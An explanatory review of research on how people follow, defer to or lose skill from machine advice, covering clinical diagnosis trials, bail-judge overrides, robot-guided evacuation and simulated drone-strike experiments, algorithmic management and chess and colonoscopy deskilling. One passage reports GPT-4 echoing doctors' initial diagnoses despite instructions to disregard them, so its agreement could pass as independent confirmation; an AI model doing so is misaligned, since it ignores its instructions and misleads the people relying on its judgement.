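The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' study answered before seeing the AI's advice and mostly kept their answers. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study answered only after seeing a suggestion, and often followed it when it was wrong. The order may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because the ear doctors also answered first and still accepted 79% of the AI answers they had disagreed with. The two studies also differed in their tasks and advice.

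In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US doctors to two groups. Both used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other wrote down their answers first, using ordinary references, and then consulted the AI. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

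| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% | – |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The differences in overall score and time between doctors who saw the AI's answer first and those who made their own judgment first could be due to chance. But those who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Six doctors in the group that judged first had not followed the instructions. Without their cases, judging first took 92 seconds longer, though leaving people out afterwards makes the comparison less reliable.

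Doctors who saw the AI's advice first did well in this trial partly because the AI was better than they were. The trial didn't test what happens when the AI's advice is usually wrong. Having doctors judge first makes it possible to see when the advice does harm, because their answers can be compared before and after they consult the AI. Doctors in the group that judged first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after consulting the AI and made them worse in 12.

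When doctors judged first, a different problem arose because the AI received their answer before giving its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, but only 3% of the time when it went first. The AI did this despite instructions to disregard the doctor's answer. A doctor might take such agreement as independent confirmation, which would repeat the radiologists' mistake. Doctors could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case separately and reading its answer only after writing their own.

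In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, some radiologists read 50 cases alone and then again with the AI's estimates. The researchers found no evidence that the order of readings affected diagnostic quality. Radiologists do not learn how much of the AI's evidence is new by judging a case first.

The gain from 75% to over 80% is larger than the gain in a 2024 trial that used the same cases and an ordinary version of GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that the 50 physicians in that trial scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement. But only 8% of their doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience with chatbots may have contributed.

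### Selective adherence among officials

Officials may also follow advice about a person when it matches a stereotype and discount it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They tested for it in the Netherlands as part of three experiments, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants.

Participants did not blindly follow an algorithm's prediction when other evidence contradicted it, and they followed it no more than a human expert's. In the second experiment, however, they were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone from an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in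 childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence that people follow advice selectively is therefore weaker for officials than for others.

Selective adherence can produce unequal results even when the algorithm is even-handed. Suppose a program flags 100 benefit claimants in each of two groups as possible fraudsters, and 40 of the flags in each group are wrong. An official acts on 90% of the flags in the group with a reputation for fraud and 60% in the other, regardless of whether the flags are right. The official then investigates 36 innocent people in the first group and 24 in the second. Overall, the official follows 75% of the flags, which looks like moderate reliance and hides the difference between the groups. Human approval has introduced the inequality, although it has also spared some innocent people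 from investigation.

### Everyday practice and judges' overrides

Like many laboratory studies, Chen's pilot included an unusually high share of AI errors, with the AI missing 14 of the 40 cancers. Suppose instead that the AI misses ten of 60 cancers among 10,000 women screened. At the pilot's rates, readers would find about seven of those ten when working alone and about four with the AI. The three extra missed cancers would have to be weighed against any that the AI helped readers find among the other 50.

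Agarwal and colleagues found no discernible difference in accuracy between their participants and the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference either. These results make it less likely that the absence of risk to patients made the participants careless. But the experiment was too short to show how doctors adjust to an AI over the years, or whether they lose skill, as some research on colonoscopy suggests.

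Records from practice cover many more decisions but usually don't show what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's advice. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports on 102,059 online primary care visits in which doctors could see an AI's list of possible diagnoses. Doctors chose a diagnosis from the list in 84% of visits and the AI's first choice in 61%. These figures measure how often doctors agreed with the AI, but not whether it influenced them or whether the diagnoses were correct.

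Judges' overrides of risk scores are even harder to evaluate. In bail cases, an algorithm may estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime if released. If the judge releases someone with a high score, the outcome becomes known, but if the judge detains someone with a low score, nobody learns what that person would have done. Because of this gap, which researchers call the selective labels problem, counting the bad outcomes among released defendants isn't enough to show whether a judge's overrides were right.

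In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared judges who received similar cases largely by chance. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Judges may also override a score for reasons other than accuracy, such as leniency towards a young defendant, and a measure of prediction errors would count some of those decisions as mistakes.

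## When the machine gives the instruction

A judge who sees a risk score still has to decide what to do about the defendant, but some machines tell people what to do. A robot guide announces an emergency and asks people to follow it, and a warehouse scanner shows a worker which shelf to go to next. People can decide against advice they disagree with, but they have to refuse an instruction, and may lose time, goodwill or a job by doing so.

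### Following a robot during a fire alarm

In 2016, Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in what looked like a real fire, and reported the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. With several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

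The researchers then filled the entrance hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All the volunteers followed the robot, although the researchers had expected that those who had seen it fail would ignore it. People questioned its directions only when it also made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

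Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable, because the hallway to the marked doorway was full of smoke and even someone who doubted the robot might have preferred another way out. The dark room is better evidence of overreliance, because people could see the obstacle for themselves.

### Following a robot towards danger

Researchers at the University of California, Merced, used virtual reality to simulate a building in which a robot gave plainly dangerous directions. Nearly three in five participants followed the robot, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026). The experiment appeared in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. The fullest account of it is 홍's (2026) article for the Korean news site Insight, *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* ("Three in five ignored the emergency exit and headed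 into the flames at a robot's word").

About 300 students each faced a simulated fire or shooting. In the fire, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke, and a heater supplied warmth. In the shooting, participants heard screams and breaking glass. Before the emergency, the robot guide took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes. When the emergency began, it told participants to follow it, and 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire.

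| What the robot did in the emergency | Participants who followed it towards danger |
|---|---|
| Humanoid robot gave directions | 69% |
| Less humanlike robot gave directions | 49% |
| Robot switched itself off | None (all fled or hid) |

The last row shows that participants could find safety by themselves, so panic or ignorance of the building can't explain why so many others went the wrong way. The gap between the two robots is also probably real, since a difference of 20 percentage points would rarely arise by chance if about a hundred people met each robot.

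*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the university, describes how the laboratory tried to rule out a simpler explanation, that participants thought the experiment required them to follow the robot. In this version, the robot told participants that they could go anywhere, then followed them for two minutes while they explored. It also told them that they could leave through any visible exit. During the shooting, simulated bystanders escaped through nearby exits while the robot led participants towards a distant one near the gunman. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020) had suggested that evacuees might follow other people rather than a robot, and this design gave participants a choice between the two.

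Students who generally liked robots were more likely to follow one into danger. In Musso and Kappes' investment experiments, by contrast, attitudes made little difference to how much people used advice. The robots' wrong turns may have put some people off, but every robot that gave directions had made mistakes, so we can't tell from the robot experiment how many more people would have followed a faultless guide. Errors do matter in calmer settings. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes errors, especially when it is an expressive conversation partner.

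### What a simulated emergency can show

Researchers use virtual reality because they can't ethically expose anyone to a real fire, and staging a convincing fake one is difficult and can injure people. But participants in a headset know they won't burn, so some may follow a robot towards the flames out of curiosity. Every student whose robot had switched off either ran or hid, which suggests they took the danger seriously, but some students with a working robot may still have followed it out of curiosity.

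*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation experiment in a matching virtual building. In both, a fire alarm sounded while participants were reading, and a robot tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of the familiar ones nearby. Participants' choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were similar in the two buildings. This supports using virtual reality to study how people respond to an alarm. It is weaker support for the virtual results with visible flames and gunfire, which have no physical counterpart.

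People may treat a virtual robot more generously than a physical one. In interviews for *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who had worked with a physical robot described limiting its autonomy, while those who had worked with a virtual one described it as supportive. Helgert (2026), reviewing research on social robots in virtual and augmented reality, calls for more realistic applications.

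The comparisons between groups are therefore more informative than the 59%. Curiosity or disbelief should affect people with either robot, so it can't easily explain why more people followed the humanoid. But it could make people more likely to follow either robot than they would be in a real fire.

### Simulated drone strikes

In the evacuation experiments, people who followed the robot put only themselves at risk. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether to fire missiles at simulated targets that might contain civilians. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so they could not keep civilians safe by never firing.

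In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. In half of the rounds, a robot disagreed with their answer, whether or not it was right. They then answered again and chose whether to fire. Nobody told them whether their answers were correct.

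| | First experiment (135 students) | Second experiment (423 people online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants would have done much better by ignoring the robot. When it agreed with them and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

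The robot was formally giving advice, since it had told participants that it was fallible and that the final decisions were theirs. But when they kept an answer it disagreed with, it put pressure on them by repeating its objection just before they decided whether to fire.

How far they should have seen through it is less clear. If two parties make independent errors and are right with probabilities h and a, they disagree on a yes-or-no question with probability

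$$h(1-a) + a(1-h)$$

A person and a robot would be expected to disagree half of the time only if at least one of them is right exactly half of the time, which is no better than guessing. Participants could have inferred from the frequent disagreement that somebody was guessing, but many probably thought it was them. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and in the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Twelve rounds are also too few to show that somebody was guessing. A person who is right 72% of the time and a robot that is right 90% of the time would disagree in at least half of 12 rounds about one time in six.

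The task was a memory test that did not resemble real military target identification, as the researchers acknowledge, and the participants weren't selected for military expertise. The experiments therefore show that the prospect of killing civilians doesn't by itself make people resist confident advice from a machine, but they can't be used to predict how often a trained drone operator would defer to it.

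### Obedience to robots and to people

People may also obey a machine without thinking that it knows better. The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied this kind of obedience to human authority in the 1960s. In a well-known version of his experiment, an experimenter told 40 volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and 26 continued to the highest level.

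In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues compared obedience to a human experimenter with obedience to a small humanoid robot. Instead of giving shocks, participants did the tedious task of renaming computer files by hand. When they wanted to stop, the human or robot urged them to continue. With the human, 86% continued to the end of the 80-minute session, compared with 46% with the robot. Belief in the robot's superior judgement can't explain much of this obedience, because the task involved no difficult question for the robot to answer.

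*Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) found no such gap in a version of Milgram's own procedure. A robot gave the orders to one group of 20 people and a human to another, and in each group 18 people pressed all ten buttons on a supposed shock generator. Both experiments were small, and they differed in the task and the robot, so they don't settle whether robots generally have less authority than people. The robots also acted for the researchers, so participants may have been obeying the university rather than the robot.

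People trust robots in positions of authority more when the robots explain themselves clearly and enforce rules consistently, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026).

### Why people follow the instruction

People in these experiments may have followed the machine's instructions because they believed it knew better, deferred to its role, were under stress, or wanted to shift responsibility. Each of these reasons can lead to the same action, so researchers need comparisons that change one while holding the others fixed.

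The drone experiments best support the explanation that people follow the machine because they believe it is competent. People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed more of their answers, and so did those who thought it was better at the task than they were. But they gave these ratings after the task, and may have rated the robot highly partly to make sense of having followed it. A stronger test would show only some people an accurate record of the robot's past performance. Robinette's team did something close to this by varying how the robot behaved before the alarm, but this made no visible difference to whether volunteers followed it. They may have thought that a robot could get lost on the way to a meeting room and still know the emergency exits.

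Robinette's team suspected that their robot had become an "authority figure", but all of the volunteers had seen the words on its side. Researchers could test whether people defer to the role by having the same robot give identical directions, introduced to some people as an emergency guide and to others as an ordinary visitor. The difference between the two robots at Merced shows that appearance matters, but not why. People might see a humanoid as more capable or as more of a companion. In the second drone experiment, participants did not rate the humanoid as more intelligent than the other robots, and its appearance had little effect on their answers. If the same was true in the evacuations, the humanoid's influence there probably came more from social factors than from perceived competence.

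Stress can't be the whole explanation. The students whose robot switched off faced the same fire or gunfire and still reached safety, and the drone task was not particularly stressful. But stress might make people more likely to follow an instruction they would otherwise question. The Merced researchers think it narrows people's attention and strengthens their urge to rely on others. Testing this would require giving people the same bad directions with and without an emergency. According to Georgia Tech's account, people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, but those simulations may have differed in other ways too.

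The evidence on responsibility is the weakest. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, Colin Holbrook says his laboratory is studying when people stop feeling personally responsible because the robot is "in charge". In Skitka's flight simulator, students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility followed more of its false directives. But people probably don't follow a robot into a fire to avoid blame, since they would be the ones harmed. Avoiding blame is a more plausible motive when the harm falls on somebody else. An experiment could tell half of the participants that they would have to defend their decisions to the people affected, then compare how often each half followed the robot.

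### How a workplace turns advice into an order

Employees have a stronger reason to worry about blame, because they may have to explain an override to a manager. Suppose an employee thinks a program's recommendation is wrong with probability q, and that the alternative is right if the program is wrong. Let B_o be the personal cost of a mistaken override, B_f the cost of following a mistaken recommendation, and K the time and trouble of justifying any override. If correct decisions cost nothing apart from K, overriding is worthwhile for the employee only if

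$$q > \frac{B_o + K}{B_o + B_f}$$

Suppose the penalty is 10 for either following a wrong recommendation or overriding a correct one, and an override needs no justification. The employee should then override when the program is more likely wrong than right. But suppose the penalty for following a wrong recommendation is only 2, because "the system recommended it" is an accepted excuse, and having to justify an override is as bad as a penalty of 1. The employee should then override only if at least 92% sure that the program is wrong. Someone who is 80% sure will follow it, so the program has real authority even though the employee still has formal authority.

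*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of asymmetry among people acting as jurors. They were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. This may be fair, since the radiologist in the first case had an extra warning, but it gives radiologists a reason to accept an AI's finding even when they think it is a false alarm.

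Officials may rarely override software even when they are allowed to. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Their reasons included lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. Those reasons would have discouraged correct overrides as well as mistaken ones, though the low rate doesn't show how many results were wrong.

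Targets can have the same effect without any rule about overrides. NaviHealth, owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth, used a program to predict how long older patients would need rehabilitation. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that employees who strayed from this target risked dismissal. Even if the target applied only to the average stay, employees would have to offset each longer stay with a shorter one. The company said the program was only a guide and did not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit by patients and their families to continue.

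Dispatch and scheduling software often makes following its instructions the easiest choice. A manager can approve a computer-generated rota with one click, but changing a single shift may mean rearranging several others by hand. On some delivery and ride-hailing apps, workers can refuse any job, but they have only seconds to accept it, and refusing too many can reduce their income by limiting their access to better jobs.

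Software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers is now common. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries for the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. About 90% of the US firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% of firms in four European countries and 40% in Japan, though these figures include some fairly simple tools. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but 28% were concerned that it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% that they couldn't easily follow the software's logic. The survey didn't include the workers who received the instructions, so it may miss some of the pressure to comply.

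### AI agents that give people tasks

AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks over many steps, have begun to assign physical work to people. *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the products, set the prices, and could ask staff at a partner company, Andon Labs, to restock the shelves. After a customer asked for a tungsten cube, Claude began stocking metal items and sold some at a loss. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman went further and let AI agents hire strangers for errands.

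Someone who receives a single task from an AI agent that can hire people online may have little chance to spot a mistake in the agent's plan. Putting a metal cube on a shelf is a reasonable request, and the worker has no reason to know that the cube's price is too low. Checking the task would not reveal the error, so the worker would not be overrelying on the agent in the strict sense. Refusing the task might not help either, because the agent can offer it to someone else.

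## What following advice does to later skill

People can catch an adviser's mistake only if they know enough to recognise it. Working with the adviser may change how much they know, and therefore how well they can judge advice later. Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after working with machine help. But many people have become better at a task by practising with a machine.

The less accurate people are, the more selective they must be about overriding the AI. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the override threshold is 2.4 for someone who is right 70% of the time. It rises to 3.8 if their accuracy falls to 60% and drops to 1.4 if their accuracy reaches 80%. A less skilled person is probably also worse at spotting the AI's errors. Someone who starts out overrelying on the AI can therefore lose enough skill that relying on it becomes their best option.

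### A help button in chess training

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested this in 2025 with a 12-week training programme, which Poulidis describes in *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* (INSEAD Knowledge). The 216 participants were chess club members with at least a year of training, and about half were 18 or younger. They could earn bonuses of up to $150, according to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026).

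All the students played training games against an engine matched to their level. At certain critical moments, an alert, or attention signal, told them that the position contained an especially good move but did not reveal it. After they moved, the program either confirmed that they had found the move or showed them what they had missed and why it mattered. The researchers randomly gave some students a button they could press at any time for an action signal, which revealed the best move and the idea behind it. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes this button as the only difference between the groups.

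| | Alerts only | Alerts and button |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement after 12 weeks | 64% | 30% |
| Requests for help per game, first week | – | about 5 |
| Requests for help per game, last week | – | about 11 |
| Training games completed | – | 24% fewer than the other group |

By the end, students with the button were asking for the best move every three or four moves, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They did better in the training games at first, but the other group eventually caught up. In tests without help, the students with the button did substantially worse, and the gap remained weeks after the training ended.

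Pressing the button, like following an action signal in a competitive game, was not overreliance in the usual sense. But the students had joined to get better at chess, and many knew that the button worked against this goal. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When the researchers asked what training they would prefer in future, 40% of the students with the button chose no tips, the most popular option.

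Part of the harm came from practicing less. Many students said that using the button made training less rewarding, which may be why they played less. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have cut the gain from 64% to about 49%. The other 19 points of the difference would have come from learning less in each game.

Asking for the move did the most harm in positions that were hard for the student but within reach, a range that educational psychologists call the zone of proximal development. In easy positions, students could have found the move themselves and had little to learn from it. In positions far beyond their level, they probably would not have found it however long they looked. In between, searching is useful practice because the student compares several moves and, if the choice is wrong, can see from the feedback which part of the reasoning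 failed. A student who copies the move has no reasoning to correct. This comparison between positions is weaker evidence than the difference between the groups, because the students chose when to press the button.

Having the button did not harm stronger players' learning any less than weaker players'. It did much less harm to students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the programme, which the researchers used as a sign of motivation, but these students still learned less than similar students without the button.

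Both groups improved more than club members who weren't in the programme. Those members may have been less keen, so the comparison can't show how much the platform helped. Nothing in the trial suggests that students with the button became worse at chess, but they improved less than half as much as they could have.

### Engine feedback after the game

A player who consults an engine only after a game has already thought through the moves without its help. But the engine's feedback is useful only if players review the right games and work out what went wrong. Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied how players use this feedback in *Who Benefits from AI?*, with data from Lichess, a free online platform where anyone can have an engine check a finished game move by move. Their data included more than 52,000 people and 403,010 games against chess programs.

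Players requested feedback on 21% of the games they won but only 11% of those they lost, even though a lost game usually contains more mistakes to learn from. Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to examine their losses.

On average, players who had requested more feedback did not play more accurately afterwards. Feedback on losses was associated with slightly better play and feedback on wins with slightly worse play, and the two cancelled out. Each analysed game was associated with a change of only about 0.05 points on a 100-point accuracy scale.

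Even the apparent benefit of studying losses may come from the motivation of the players who do it. Motivated players are more likely to review a painful defeat, but also to solve puzzles and read chess books. To separate the effects of feedback and motivation, Riedl and Bogert used differences in access, such as whether a player had discovered the feedback feature yet and how much other people were using it that day. After this correction, neither kind of feedback had an average effect on later play.

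The correction is open to doubt, because players may discover the feature just when they start to take chess more seriously. The analysis also covered at most 50 games per player, played over 53 days on average, and few people improve much at chess in that time. The finding that players prefer to review their wins is better supported than the finding that the reviews taught them nothing.

Without the correction, stronger players gained more per analysed game than weaker ones, so the skill gap widened as people used the engine. This need not conflict with the training trial, where skill offered no protection. Resisting the advice button during a game takes self-control, while learning from a defeat also takes enough knowledge to understand why the engine marks a move as a mistake.

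Riedl and Bogert also found that players began to play more alike. They compared the variety of openings on the platform before and after 42 updates. Variety fell after updates that involved the analysis feature and rose after the others. Some of the drop may be progress, if players were abandoning bad openings. But people who all learn from one machine may also pick up its blind spots, and would then catch fewer of its errors. Chess engines make so few errors that this hardly matters, but it could matter more with a medical AI.

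### Giving up sooner after a few minutes of help

Help can also change how long people are willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, some with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The second experiment was an improved version of the first, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

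| Final three problems, without AI | Had AI before | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, first fraction experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Solved, second fraction experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Solved, reading experiment | 76% | 89% |
| Skipped, first fraction experiment | 20% | 11% |
| Skipped, second fraction experiment | 10% | 7% |
| Skipped, reading experiment | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by copying from the AI. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a short test given before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping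 could be due to chance.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

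Glessmer objects that participants on a flat fee had good reason to finish quickly, and that she wouldn't have felt like doing fractions either after a dozen problems with an AI. The people without AI received the same fee and could skip just as easily, so pay alone can't explain why the groups differed. But her objection does affect how to interpret the difference, which could reflect annoyance at losing a convenient tool or missed practice on the earlier problems, rather than a loss of ability that people had before.

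Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working unaided feel harder than before. They also suggest that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they are capable of. Either process could build up with daily use, but the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments don't show whether the effect grows or disappears by the next day.

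Evidence over longer periods is less rigorous. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes research that compared changes in students who started using AI with changes in students who hadn't started yet. Six months after first use, homework scores had risen by 18% and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. The results rely on students' own reports of when they started, and assume that both groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. That assumption would fail if students started using AI because school was getting harder.

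### Colonoscopy without the AI

The people in these experiments were mostly learning or doing unfamiliar puzzles, and experts' skills may be harder to lose. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined this in a 2025 paper on colonoscopy, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI tool that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors then used it in some examinations but not in others.

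In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The comparison was observational and included no doctors who never received the tool, so anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the season or the reasons patients came in, could have contributed to the drop. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which makes the drop more surprising because men are more likely to have adenomas. But the paper doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, so they may simply have been working faster. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, which suggests that the missed growths were mostly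 less dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after working with AI.

Later research is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

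| Examinations with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The before-to-after changes in both groups could be due to chance. For inexperienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI were 1.03 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish ratio of 0.69 lies outside both intervals, though the two projects counted different growths. The inexperienced doctors also had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, so ordinary learning might have hidden some loss of skill.

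Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI in other examinations when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors might search less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover once it is gone. This can't be the whole explanation, because a Japanese group led by Okumura also measured unaided examinations over three years while the AI was in use, and found no decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the Japanese research took place at a single centre, and some of the researchers had developed the AI.

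If deskilling occurs, it could distort estimates of how much the AI helps. Zhou cites a synthesis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Suppose the doctors in these trials alternated between working with and without AI, and that this lowered their unaided rate by six points. The real gain over doctors who had never used AI would then be two points instead of eight. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, but testing it requires checking which doctors in each trial had already worked with AI.

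### Players who learned from machines

Chess computers offer the longest record of people improving with a machine's help. The first commercial models appeared in the 1970s, and players gained access to them at different times. Researchers can therefore separate the computers' effect from general progress in chess by comparing players whose access changed with others over the same years. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used data on over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, and found that access to a chess computer improved players' results. An earlier version, *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (2023), drew on the spread of the computers in Western Europe and the Soviet Union.

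The computers helped because good human training partners were scarce. A player in a small town could now practise against a decent opponent every evening. According to the published abstract, the computers were an imperfect substitute because players who trained with them did not learn to exploit the kinds of mistakes people make.

These machines were opponents, so the player still had to find every move and deal with the consequences. The students with the help button also played against a machine, but they could have a second machine play for them.

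Elite chess players have improved during the same decades in which engines became superhuman. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalić and Vaci analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and linked substantial improvements to the spread of personal computers and the internet in the late 1990s, and to the arrival of neural-network engines in the late 2010s. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) examined 11.6 million decisions and found a more gradual pattern, with quality mostly rising steadily over four decades.

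Steady improvement is harder to credit to engines alone, because databases, better coaching and a larger pool of young professionals could also produce it. Some of it may also come from engine preparation that players memorised without understanding. But the record is evidence against the idea that constant access to a much stronger adviser must erode skill, because elite players consult engines every day and must then play without them. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that the influence of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, had made him "a very different player in terms of style".

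Go allows a sharper comparison because programs overtook the best players suddenly, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a modern program to score more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. Players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also departed from earlier human play more often, and these departures were more likely than before to be good. This doesn't contradict the loss of variety on Lichess, since players can all replace traditional moves with the same new ones. Players may also have memorised new moves from a program, so better moves don't by themselves prove better understanding.

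Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach understanding directly. They searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that led it to a particular plan, and kept those that didn't appear in human games and that another program could learn from examples. They then turned these patterns into chess positions. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where the fighting was, while AlphaZero withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side.

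Four top grandmasters tried to solve chess positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices. Afterwards, all four matched AlphaZero's moves more often than before. With only four players and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of this came from the teaching and how much from getting used to the task. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero, not results in later games. But the grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood the plans, which generations of human players had overlooked.

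### When help teaches

Where people improved, they generally had to make their own attempt. Players facing a chess computer chose every move, and the grandmasters tried the positions before they saw the answers. The button let students skip the attempt. The training trial is the best evidence that making an attempt matters, because both groups had the same engine, alerts and move-by-move feedback.

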